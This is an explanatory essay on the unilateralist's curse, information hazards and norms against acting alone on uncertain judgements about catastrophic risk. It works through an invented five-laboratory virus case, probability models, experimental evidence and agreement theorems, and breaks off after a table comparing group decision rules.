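# Acting on uncertain judgements about catastrophic risk: the unilateralist's curse, information hazards and norms against acting alone

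## What it means to act alone on an uncertain judgement

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as a severe pandemic, and it is existential if it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People who work to reduce such risks sometimes have knowledge or a technical power that any one of them could use without asking anyone else. They have to judge whether to publish a dangerous finding or release a powerful tool, and they can seldom run a test first. Much of the debate centres on two ideas that the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to develop. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an initiative to happen too often when each well-meaning agent acts on their own estimate of its value. An information hazard is a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Both are harder to manage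 because people can rarely tell from experience who judged well.

### Five laboratories and one result

An invented case combines these difficulties. Laboratories in Lisbon, Nairobi, Osaka, Toronto and Wellington study the same cattle virus, which occasionally infects a farm worker but does not spread further. Within a few months of each other, all five discover that a small change would let it pass easily from person to person. Each director assumes that the others have found this too. Four think the result should stay private because somebody could use it to make a weapon. The director in Lisbon is inclined to publish. She argues that the virus might mutate this way on its own, and that vaccine makers cannot prepare for something they don't know about. All five directors want fewer deaths. If she publishes, nobody will know for years whether the paper did good or harm, and quite possibly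 nobody ever will.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) open *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with a similar story. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus, and one of them mentions it at a conference against the judgement of most of the group. They call this a unilateralist situation, in which each of several agents can carry out or block an initiative whatever the others think. Even if four agents decline to act, a fifth still can. The agents need not know who the others are.

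The result itself is an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, limited the term to true information, leaving aside the more obvious harm from falsehoods. The term refers to a risk of harm, which may never occur. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis suggests using "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect danger, since otherwise "information hazard" would cover all of biology. The directors do have a specific reason. Their finding is also dual use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses, which is common. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, say that no clear line separates biological knowledge that could only do harm from knowledge that is safe to share; even an account of how an ordinary medicine works could help someone to defeat it.

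The directors have no prospect of finding out whether they decided well. Feedback is weak when evidence about the quality of a decision is rare, late, ambiguous or absent. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists weak feedback among the marks of a "fragile" field, where well-meant mistakes do the most damage. It classes the reduction of extinction risk as fragile and global health, where people can often measure success, as safer.

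### Expected value and error

The expected value of an act is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose publication has a one in five chance of speeding up a vaccine that would save 40,000 lives, and a one in a thousand chance of enabling an attack that would kill ten million people. The expected benefit is 8,000 lives and the expected harm is 10,000, so publication has an expected value of minus 2,000 lives compared with silence. If the Lisbon director puts the chance of an attack at one in two thousand, the expected harm falls to 5,000 lives and the expected value of publication rises to plus 3,000. She disagrees with the first calculation only about the probability of an attack, which is tiny and which nobody can measure.

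Bostrom and colleagues treat each agent's estimate as the true value plus an error. If the true value is minus 2,000, the five estimates might look like this:

| Laboratory | Error | Estimate (lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Wellington | −3,500 | −5,500 |
| Nairobi | −1,500 | −3,500 |
| Toronto | −500 | −2,500 |
| Osaka | +500 | −1,500 |
| Lisbon | +5,000 | +3,000 |

The errors cancel, so the average of the five estimates is exactly right. The paper still appears, because the director with the largest positive error is the one who acts.

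The errors in this table are independent, so Wellington's pessimistic estimate carries no information about Toronto's mistake. Errors correlate when they have a common cause. If all five directors had relied on one report that understated what terrorists can do, all five would have leaned towards publishing, and their agreement would have been little stronger as evidence than a single opinion. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, the working-paper version of the same article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede that real agents probably share some information and start from different assumptions, and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex. They also distinguish random error from bias. If optimism skews everyone's estimates upwards, even an agent with no colleagues may go ahead with something harmful, and the curse is not the cause.

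A careful director would combine her new estimate with her prior, which is what she believed before she worked through the case, to reach a posterior. Say she would have guessed beforehand that publishing such a finding is worth about minus 4,000 lives, and her new estimate is plus 3,000. If the errors in both are normally distributed and she trusts them equally, her posterior expectation is midway between them, at minus 500, and she should hold the paper back. With a prior centred on zero, it would be plus 1,500, and she would publish. 80,000 Hours explains that an option may look unusually good because it is, or because someone has made an unusually large mistake about it, so the best-looking options tend to be closer to the average than they seem. How far to discount an estimate depends on the prior, though, and there is little to base a prior on when a finding has few precedents.

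### Irreversible acts and the price of waiting

If the Lisbon director holds back now, she can still publish next year, but if she publishes now, no retraction will make readers forget the result. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) takes his useful sense of irreversibility from economics, since every loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time runs one way. When people do not know how large or how likely a lasting loss would be, it is worth paying something to keep their choices open while they learn. Economists call the worth of that flexibility option value. Reversible acts raise a milder version of the directors' problem, and Bostrom and colleagues mention the resources that people waste on undoing mistakes, the harm that occurs before anyone notices it, and the tug-of-war that can follow when agents keep undoing each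 other's work.

Option value favours waiting only while waiting keeps options open. In Sunstein's main example, climate change, waiting closes them off. Those who wanted to research first and act later would have let gases build up that stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Waiting could also close off options with the cattle virus. If the virus makes the change by itself next winter, vaccine makers will have lost months in which they might have prepared.

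Strong versions of the precautionary principle call for strict regulation of any activity that might do harm, even on speculative evidence. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, had already argued that such a rule forbids every option, including inaction, because every option carries risks. Long testing of new drugs, for example, protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from patients who need them. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein still recommends special precautions against catastrophe, partly because people fail to appreciate how much a truly catastrophic loss affects an expected value.

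Withholding information as a precaution can hinder work on treatments. In 2013 researchers reported what they thought was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues observe that this severely limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. Other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism that produces the toxin, and their tests contradicted the finding about antitoxins.

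Staying silent therefore needs as much justification as publishing. If the true value in the directors' case had been plus 2,000, a Lisbon director who deferred to her four colleagues would have allowed 2,000 more deaths in expectation, and no one could have identified the people who died.

### Honest error, self-interest and racing

The five directors share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it. Someone who saw only the published Lisbon paper could not distinguish this situation from two others, and a remedy for one often won't help with another.

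The Lisbon director might agree with her colleagues that publication will probably do harm, but still want to publish for the sake of her career. More evidence of harm would not change her decision, since she already accepts that harm is likely. Different incentives might, such as a journal that rejects such papers or a funder that attaches conditions. At present, incentives in biology mostly favour disclosure. Lewis and colleagues note that funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public, and that universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers. Selfishness and error can also occur together, because selfish people misjudge their own interests too, as Bostrom and colleagues add in a note.

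Racing can lead to disaster even when nobody is mistaken. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

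If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each team in the model chooses a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety where µ is at least *en*, and no team can gain by changing its choice alone. When µ and the enmity *e* both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity is halved, two teams choose full safety, while five still run a 60% risk.

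Every team in this model knows exactly how much danger it is accepting, so pooling their judgements would achieve nothing. The teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues consider trust between the teams, shared technology, mergers and agreements as remedies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states competing to build AI far beyond human ability, and there too the outcome depends on payoffs. Each state responds to its rival's policy and weighs the possible loss from a catastrophe against what it expects to gain from the race. A state that fears the catastrophe enough may stop racing out of self-interest.

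People sometimes describe the unilateralist's curse as a problem of this competitive kind. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to accounts that present the curse as a collective action problem without mentioning that its central result depends on agents who reason badly about their own position. The objection matters for the choice of remedy, because directors who share a goal can do better by reasoning better about their own estimates, while the racing teams already reason correctly and are still in danger.

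The conditions are harder to tell apart in practice than in a model, because people protecting their own interests also appeal to the common good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes presumably serve national interests, and others may express an honest view of what is best for everyone. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the text would impede peace talks. A director who stands to gain a famous paper would also find it hard to be certain of her own motives.

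### How the difficulties compound

People usually check a doubtful judgement by asking someone else. The Lisbon director could write to Osaka, but she only assumes that Osaka has the result, and if she is wrong, her letter would reveal it. An epidemiologist or a security official could correct her estimate, but each would first have to learn the secret. Bostrom and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot judge whether to release dangerous knowledge without knowing what it is, and that telling them amounts to releasing it. They suggest that the experts imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew. That is better than nothing, but the director would have to imagine those votes using her own understanding of the danger, which is what she needs to check.

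Her colleagues have no safe way to stop her either. A public protest would advertise the finding. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy show hostile readers which approaches experts think most dangerous, and Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an effort to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. The four also can't count on silence to last, because someone else could find the same information independently, as has already happened four times in this story.

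If the Lisbon director does publish, she will probably never learn that she was wrong. A paper with a one in a thousand chance of leading to an attack will almost certainly not lead to one, and the next director who faces the choice will see a precedent that went well. Weak feedback also undercuts the case for delay, since putting off the benefits of publication to keep an option open makes sense only if knowledge grows in the meantime. If she learns nothing in a year, her estimate will be the same, and her four colleagues will each have had another year in which to change their minds and publish.

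## Why the most optimistic judge decides

The cattle virus paper appeared because a single director badly overestimated its value. One such case could be bad luck, but Bostrom and colleagues use a probability model to show that groups in which any member can act alone make this mistake systematically, and more often the more members they have.

### The model

Suppose that any of N agents can carry out an initiative, such as publishing a paper. Its true value, V, is the same whoever acts, and a second agent who acts adds nothing. Nobody knows V. Each agent's estimate is V plus an independent random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. Everyone is a naive agent, meaning she acts whenever her own estimate is positive.

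If V is negative, an agent goes wrong only when her error is larger than −V, which lifts her estimate above zero. She avoids this with probability F(−V). The initiative fails to happen only if all N agents avoid it, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one agent wrongly acts is therefore:

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

In their illustrations, Bostrom and colleagues draw errors from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of errors lie between −1 and +1. The table gives the results for an initiative with a true value of −1.

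| Agents | Chance that someone wrongly acts | Average error of the highest estimate | Typical error of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 29.2% | +0.56 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 49.9% | +1.03 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 57.8% | +1.16 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 82.2% | +1.54 | 0.32 |

According to the paper, the risk passes 50% with four agents, but the exact figure for four is just under 50%, so it takes five. For the laboratories, the errors in the earlier table have a standard deviation of about 2,800 lives. If errors are normally distributed with that standard deviation and the true value of publication is minus 2,000 lives, there is about a 75% chance that at least one of the five directors publishes.

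The risk keeps growing with N because each added agent multiplies the probability that everyone abstains by a number below 1. One agent has only a 2.3% chance of wrongly undertaking an initiative worth −2, but among a hundred agents the chance that at least one does so is 90%. Bostrom and colleagues prove that the risk approaches certainty as N grows, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the initiative look good. The risk also depends on the size of the errors. With five agents and a true value of −1, doubling the errors' standard deviation raises the risk from 58% to 84%, and halving it lowers the risk to 11%.

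Good initiatives almost always go ahead, because they are blocked only if every agent underrates them enough to reject them. When five naive agents can each undertake an initiative worth +1, the chance that all five reject it is about one in 10,000. But the group undertakes slightly bad initiatives almost as often as slightly good ones, going ahead with 95% of those worth −0.1 and 98% of those worth +0.1.

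Bostrom and colleagues use the rabbits of Australia as a historical example. Almost no wild rabbits lived there in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported one or two dozen from England, and he reportedly said, "The introduction of a few rabbits could do little harm." Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The case fits the model in that Austin seems to have sincerely thought the rabbits harmless, and it took only one person to release them. Otherwise the fit is loose. The model assumes that people act for the common good, but Austin wanted something to hunt. Bostrom and colleagues also give no evidence that other landowners had considered the idea and rejected it.

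### Auctions, juries and vetoes

Economists know this pattern from auctions. Suppose five firms bid for the right to drill an oil field that would be worth 100 million dollars to any of them, and each firm relies on its own geologists. If every firm bids what its geologists estimate, the firm with the highest estimate wins and will probably pay more than the field is worth. This is the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders. As the third column of the table shows, the highest of ten estimates is too high by 1.54 on average, compared with 0.56 for the higher of two.

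Bostrom and colleagues named the unilateralist's curse after the winner's curse, and the arithmetic is the same. But a firm that overbids loses its own money, while an agent who misjudges the common good may harm everyone, including the people who judged correctly.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and the jurors err independently, a majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of this theorem. Independent errors tend to cancel in an average, so the last column of the table shrinks as agents join. But each new agent adds another chance of an extreme error, so the third column grows. A sixth competent director would make the average estimate more reliable but would also make publication of a harmful paper more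 likely.

The bias reverses in a spoiler case, where any one agent can block an initiative. The most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome, and good initiatives fail too often. If five agents each hold a veto over an initiative worth +1, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it, while an initiative worth −1 gets through about once in 10,000 times. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth, in which the goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed there. Treaties that every signatory must ratify carry the same risk, as do committees that cannot meet unless everyone attends. Giving every laboratory a veto over publication would therefore only replace too much publication with too little.

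### Shared errors and self-selected agents

Much of this depends on the errors being independent. If all the directors made exactly the same error, the chance of wrongly undertaking an initiative worth −1 would be 15.9% however many directors there were. With five directors, the chance is 58% if their errors are independent and 41% if half of the variance in each director's error comes from a common source. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance still approaches certainty as the number of directors grows, but partial correlation slows the increase.

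Shared pessimism can offset the curse. Suppose five agents all tend to underrate an initiative by 1, on top of their random errors. The chance that at least one of them undertakes an initiative worth −1 drops from 58% to 11%, while an initiative worth +1 still goes ahead 97% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the curse could usefully balance pessimism but suspect that such cases are rare. With enough additional agents, the group would again act too often.

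The people able to act may also be unusually optimistic, because ability is partly a matter of choice. Someone who thinks a technology is a bad idea is less likely to spend years learning to build it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this as a problem for votes among capable agents, since the sceptics are no longer there to vote, but it also affects how many agents the model should count. Suppose ten laboratories could have worked on the cattle virus, and the five with the lowest opinion of such work dropped out early. If the same opinions would have determined who published, those five would have been the least willing to publish anyway. The highest of the ten estimates is therefore still in the group, and the risk that someone publishes a finding worth −1 is still 82%. A director who counted only her own laboratory and the four others with the result would put the risk at 58%.

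The argument also assumes that nobody can stop an initiative once someone has acted. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but doubts that it applies as widely as it seems to, because institutions often catch bad initiatives later. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. Many others are running similar searches, so the argument would seem to favour caution. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages designed to find such dangers. Similarly, he argues that an entrepreneur with an idea everyone else dismisses will probably fail, but that a market economy benefits from many people trying.

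By the same reasoning, the curse matters most where nothing else would correct an individual's mistaken judgement. Armstrong names rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies as examples. When manufacturers put lead in petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective means of controlling pollution, so the product's designer should have taken far more care than one who could count on a regulator to correct mistakes. The curse is worse still for extreme risks, because data are scarce and experts rely on different theoretical models, so their estimates diverge. In the model of the curse, this means a larger standard deviation. The cattle virus belongs in this group. A journal could refuse the Lisbon paper, but the director could post it online the same afternoon.

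### Allowing for the silence of others

A firm that understands the winner's curse bids less than its own estimate, which economists call bid shading. Before the auction, the firm works out what the oil field would be worth if every other firm had estimated less, as winning would imply, and bids no more than that. It can do this without seeing the other estimates. Losing costs it nothing, so it only has to prepare for winning.

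An agent in a unilateralist situation can reason the same way. Her choice makes a difference only if nobody else would act, and in that case everyone else has judged the initiative less favourably than she has. She should therefore estimate its value assuming that all the others have decided against it, even though she does not know what they decided.

To calculate this with Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies three things for each possible true value V: how likely she thought V was beforehand, how likely her own estimate x would be if V were true, and how likely it is that the other N − 1 estimates would all fall below x. The third factor, F(x − V)ᴺ⁻¹, is small when V is high, so it shifts her belief towards lower values. The formula printed in the paper averages over every estimate she might have received, which removes this effect, because each of N identical agents has a 1/N chance of holding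 the highest estimate whatever V is. She therefore has to use her actual estimate in the calculation.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before an agent acts on it, assuming that the true values of initiatives are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act on any positive estimate. With two agents the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. An agent who receives an estimate of exactly 1 and ignores the other agents would expect a true value of 0.5, because her prior pulls the estimate halfway back to zero. If she is in a group of four and supposes that the other three would not act, the expected value falls to zero, and she has no reason to proceed.

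The table compares four naive agents with four who all use the threshold of 1.

| True value | Four naive agents act | Four agents with a threshold of 1 act |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| −0.5 | 77.1% | 24.2% |
| +0.5 | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| +1 | 99.9% | 93.8% |

The careful group misses more good initiatives, mostly ones that are only mildly good. It misses nearly a quarter of those worth +0.5, while the naive group misses fewer than one in a hundred. The careful group still does much better overall. Averaged over all the initiatives that might come up, four naive agents achieve a value of 0.23 per initiative, less than the 0.28 that one agent would achieve alone. Four agents with the threshold achieve 0.33, and perfect knowledge would bring 0.40. So extra judges do harm when they ignore each other's existence and some good when they allow for it, even if they don't communicate.

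The Lisbon director decided to publish using a prior centred on zero, but she did not account for the other laboratories. If her uncertainty has the same standard deviation as the errors in the table of five estimates, about 2,800 lives, the best threshold for five agents is about 3,200. Her estimate of plus 3,000 is just below that, so she should not publish.

The thresholds are right only if all the agents know the prior and the distribution of errors, have independent evidence, and know that the others are using the same threshold. She also has to guess how many laboratories have the result, though this matters less than it might seem, because the threshold rises fastest at the start. It rises by 0.54 from one agent to two, but by only about 0.13 from four to five. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage such reasoning, since human minds are limited and the value of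 a real decision is seldom given as a single number.

### Why following one's own signal is not an equilibrium

The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* extends the same idea using a model that Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) developed for juries. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote to convict matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a clever juror considers what she could infer if they all did. In the version for unilateralists, an initiative is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of N agents privately receives a favourable or unfavourable signal, which is correct with probability p > 1/2. All the agents want the initiative to happen if it is good and not if it is bad, and they regard the two possible mistakes as equally serious.

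Suppose that everyone simply follows her own signal. This would be a Nash equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing her own behaviour while the rest kept to theirs. Take an agent with a favourable signal. Her choice matters only if the other N − 1 agents stay silent, and since they follow their signals, their silence would mean that all N − 1 signals were unfavourable. Her own signal cancels one of these and leaves N − 2 against her. The probability that the initiative is good is then:

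1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᴺ⁻²)

An agent's decision to speak changes the outcome only if everyone else stays silent. If the others are following their own signals, their silence means that all of their signals were unfavourable. Assume that speaking is equally likely to help or harm, by the same amount, and that each agent's signal is independent and 75% accurate. The chance that speaking helps, when only one agent has a favourable signal, is then 25% with three agents, 1 in 28 with five and about 1 in 1.6 million with fifteen. That agent does better to ignore her signal and stay silent. With three or more agents, it is therefore not an equilibrium for everyone to follow their own signals, and naive agents, who do so anyway, are making a mistake by their own standards.

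The reasoning for staying silent also undermines itself once everyone adopts it. If all the agents stayed silent whatever signals they received, their silence would carry no information. An agent with a favourable signal would again put the chance that the initiative is good at 75%, so she should act.

The way out is to act on a favourable signal only some of the time. Say that each agent does so with probability r and never acts on an unfavourable one. If the initiative is good, another agent receives a favourable signal with probability p and so stays silent with probability 1 − rp. If it is bad, she stays silent with probability 1 − r(1 − p). An agent will be willing to leave her action to chance only if acting and not acting look equally good to her, which happens when:

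p(1 − rp)ᴺ⁻¹ = (1 − p)(1 − r(1 − p))ᴺ⁻¹

The left side measures how likely it is that the initiative is good, the agent's signal is favourable and nobody else acts. The right side is the same for a bad initiative. Write k for the (N − 1)th root of (1 − p)/p. Taking that root of both sides and rearranging gives:

r = (1 − k) / (p − k(1 − p))

With fifteen agents and signals that are 75% accurate, k is about 0.925 and r is about 0.15. An agent with a favourable signal should therefore decide privately and at random, with about a 15% chance of acting.

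These agents undertake a bad initiative about 43% of the time, compared with 99% for fifteen naive agents. They also fail to undertake a good one about 18% of the time, which naive agents almost never do. Overall they reach the right outcome in 70% of cases, compared with 51% for the naive group and 75% for a single agent who follows her own signal. The number of agents makes little difference to the risk of undertaking a bad initiative, which is also about 43% with five agents and settles at about 42% as the number grows without limit.

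Rational agents thus avoid a near-certain mistake, which is the main claim of the post, but with evidence this crude they still decide poorly as a group. The careful groups in the previous model did better than one agent alone because their estimates varied in strength, and only the agents with the strongest evidence acted. Here every favourable signal is equally strong, so agents can hold back only at random. The results also depend on how much worse it is to act wrongly than to hold back wrongly. If it is a little over twice as bad, agents proceed only when the probability that the initiative is good is at least 70%. The risk of undertaking a bad initiative then drops from 43% to 12%, but two-thirds of good initiatives fail.

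Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves the general result behind such examples. When identical agents cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. If the strategy involves chance, the equilibrium is weak. An agent who decided always to act on a favourable signal, or never to, would leave the expected result unchanged as long as the others kept randomising. A single agent therefore loses nothing by departing, but if many depart in the same direction, the group moves back towards recklessness or paralysis. Armstrong adds that agents who could take different roles might well do better than any shared strategy allows. In the fifteen-agent example, they could let one agent decide and be right 75% of the time.

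The post and the original paper disagree less than the post's title suggests. Bostrom and colleagues use a similar example in a note, with a green light that is correct 75% of the time, and conclude that agents should sometimes ignore it, though they think people are usually unable to reason this way. The post argues, more hopefully, that many people, or at least some firms, do the rational thing by default. Experiments can partly settle which view is right.

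### Whether people reason this way

Holt and Sherman (1994) tested whether people ask what they should believe if their own choice turns out to matter. In their game, a buyer bids for something whose value only the seller knows. In the first version, the seller's acceptance is bad news about the value, so the buyer should bid less. In the second it is good news, so the buyer should bid more. In the third there is nothing to infer. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares the mean bids with the predictions of several theories. Buyers bid 3.78 on average in the first version, where the rational bid was 3.00, and 0.74 in the second, where it was 1.00. In the third they bid 2.03, almost exactly the rational 2.00. They could evidently work out a good bid when there was nothing to infer, but they missed the information in the seller's behaviour. In the first two versions, their bids were even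 further off than those predicted for buyers who ignore that information completely.

Cox (2014), in *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, found much the same in groups of five. Each player received a private clue about the value of a joint project and chose whether to contribute. In the main game, the project went ahead only if at least four players contributed. A player whose contribution counted could therefore infer that others had seen good clues, and should have been more willing to contribute. In a second game, the project went ahead only if no more than two contributed, so she could infer the opposite and should have been less willing. In a third, the other players' clues had no bearing on the project's value to her. Rational players would have behaved quite differently in the three games, but Cox's subjects behaved similarly in all of them, and their choices in the first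 and third were indistinguishable. They also departed from the rational prediction in the third game, where there was nothing to infer, so some of their mistakes had a cause other than failing to make the inference.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites two other studies as grounds for optimism about human judgement. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) had laboratory subjects vote as jurors and found that individuals did respond to the odd logic of unanimity, although the theory predicted the verdicts of whole juries less well. Hendricks and colleagues (2003) studied firms' real bids in federal auctions and found them impressively rational. Such firms bid often, use their own money, have specialists to advise them, and later find out what they bought. The Lisbon director may have specialists but has none of the other advantages.

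*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary ones with another 847, on decisions that any one person could impose on a group. Everyone with this power had the same goal but different information. Some experiments put scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, while others had members of the public play games for money. Participants often imposed an event that, based on their own information, looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. But people also dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and participants sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. Overall, they usually acted alone too often. The dislike of responsibility made this less frequent when only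 a few people could act and knew that the stakes were high.

Baldava's computer simulation of one of these games, in *Unilateralist*, shows roughly how large the error is. A prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each player gets a private clue that is between 51% and 100% reliable and decides how reliable a clue pointing to B must be before insisting on it. The figures are approximate because Baldava fitted simple formulas to the experimental data. In groups of three playing for one cent, the average player required about 76%, close to the rational threshold of about 75%. In a group of forty, the rational threshold would be about 96%, but under the fitted formulas players required only about 77%. If all forty required 77%, the group would wrongly open B about nine times in ten when the prize was in A, compared with about one time in twenty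 at the rational threshold.

The players were therefore cautious enough in small groups but hardly adjusted as the groups grew. They reacted more to the size of the prize, although the rational threshold in this game does not depend on it. On Baldava's fit, raising the prize from one cent to a dollar increased the average threshold by 4.4 points, as much as adding 176 people to the group would have.

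## Rules for deciding as a group, and when acting alone is justified

Since people seldom correct for the curse on their own, Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity. Under it, anyone in a unilateralist situation who wants to serve the common good should become less ready to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same. In a spoiler case, they should become less ready to block. The principle still allows people to act alone. A director with one colleague has less to correct for than a director with forty, and a group that corrected too much would lose good initiatives.

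Agents can follow the principle in three ways. They can share their evidence and reasoning to try to reach agreement. They can each adjust their own belief to allow for what the others probably think. Or they can "comply in action, defy in thought", as Bostrom and colleagues put it, by keeping their own view but leaving the decision to the group or to one of its members.

### Sharing evidence and adjusting beliefs

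Sharing estimates is the best option when it is possible. For an initiative worth −1, five agents who average their estimates and act on the result cut the risk of wrongly going ahead from 57.8% to 1.3%. But agents may be unable to find one another, or to compare estimates without revealing the secret. Full discussion doesn't guarantee agreement either. Cowen and Hanson (2004) observe in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people often disagree more after a long exchange of views.

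In theory, rational people should agree after exchanging much less than their full evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posterior probabilities for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

Suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each privately tosses it once. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw without being told, and both move to 1/2. In the same way, directors who already had the result could learn from each other's estimates without sharing any laboratory details.

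Two people can each know the other's probability for an event and still disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, labelled here W, X, Y and Z. The event happens in W and Z. Ann can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and Ben can tell only whether it is Z. If the true state is W, Ann puts the chance of the event at 1/2 and Ben puts it at 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. They can still disagree because Ben's number is not common knowledge. Ben cannot rule out Y, and in Y Ann would not know whether his number was 1/3 or 1.

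If they announce their numbers in turn, the disagreement disappears. Ben says 1/3, so Ann learns that the state is not Z. She still says 1/2. If the state were Y, she would now have said 0, so Ben can rule out Y, and he moves to 1/2.

The general proof starts with P, the smallest set of states that the two people have common knowledge of being in. Ann's information divides P into separate pieces. If it is common knowledge that her probability for the event is q₁, then it must be q₁ in every piece, so the probability of the event within P as a whole is also q₁. Ben's information divides P differently, but if it is common knowledge that his probability is q₂, the same argument shows that the probability of the event within P is q₂. They share a prior, so these two probabilities are the same, and q₁ = q₂.

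Perfect common knowledge is rare, but approximate versions of the theorem hold without it. One requires people only to believe the relevant facts with probability at least *p*, believe with probability at least *p* that the others do too, and so on. In *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, Pacuit and Yang (2025) describe a result that if two people have a common prior and this kind of shared belief about their posteriors, those posteriors can differ by at most 1 − *p*, or five percentage points if *p* is 0.95. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) also rules out substantial disagreement under a different weakening of common knowledge.

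The shared prior is much harder to do without. If the Lisbon director has always thought terrorists less capable than her colleagues do, and not because of anything she has learned, exchanging estimates may not lead them to agree. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Aumann notes that people who respect each other still disagree heartily. This could count against Harsanyi, but Aumann suggests the reason may instead be that people suspect each other of systematic bias or disregard information they find unpleasant.

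Cowen and Hanson think most disagreement comes from random influences on belief and from people's assumption that they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. People disapprove of this assumption in others, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, usually through self-deception. Imprecise evidence can also divide people who share the same prior beliefs. In an example from *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), a scientific panel tells two policymakers that one of two sets of probabilities is correct. Each policymaker picks the set closer to their prior beliefs, but they measure closeness differently, so they choose different sets.

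Even complete agreement about probabilities might not settle what to do. Two directors could agree on the chances of an attack and of a vaccine but still disagree about how to weigh one against the other. Cowen and Hanson extend the theorem to moral questions only for people who believe such questions have objectively correct answers.

Some philosophers hold the equal weight view, which says that someone who disagrees with an equally competent person should treat that person's opinion as being as good as her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) illustrates this with two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and reach $43 and $45. If they are usually equally accurate, neither should stay confident in her answer just because it is her own. Giving all five laboratories' estimates equal weight would move the Lisbon director's estimate from plus 3,000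 lives to the true value of minus 2,000.

She could also use the higher threshold that suits a group of five, without hearing from anyone. If all five did this, they would undertake an initiative worth −1 about 8% of the time.

### Leaving the decision to others

A person who suspends judgement about whether publication is a good idea still has to decide whether to publish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that being undecided about an act usually amounts to not doing it. A group that never reaches agreement therefore still needs a rule for what its members do. The table compares the rules whose performance can be derived from the model, assuming five agents with independent errors.

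| Rule | Wrongly undertakes an initiative worth −1 | Wrongly rejects an initiative worth +1 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% | Nothing |
| One designated decider | 15.9% | 15.9% | Agreement on who decides |
| Shared higher threshold | 8% | 5% | The same calculation by everyone |
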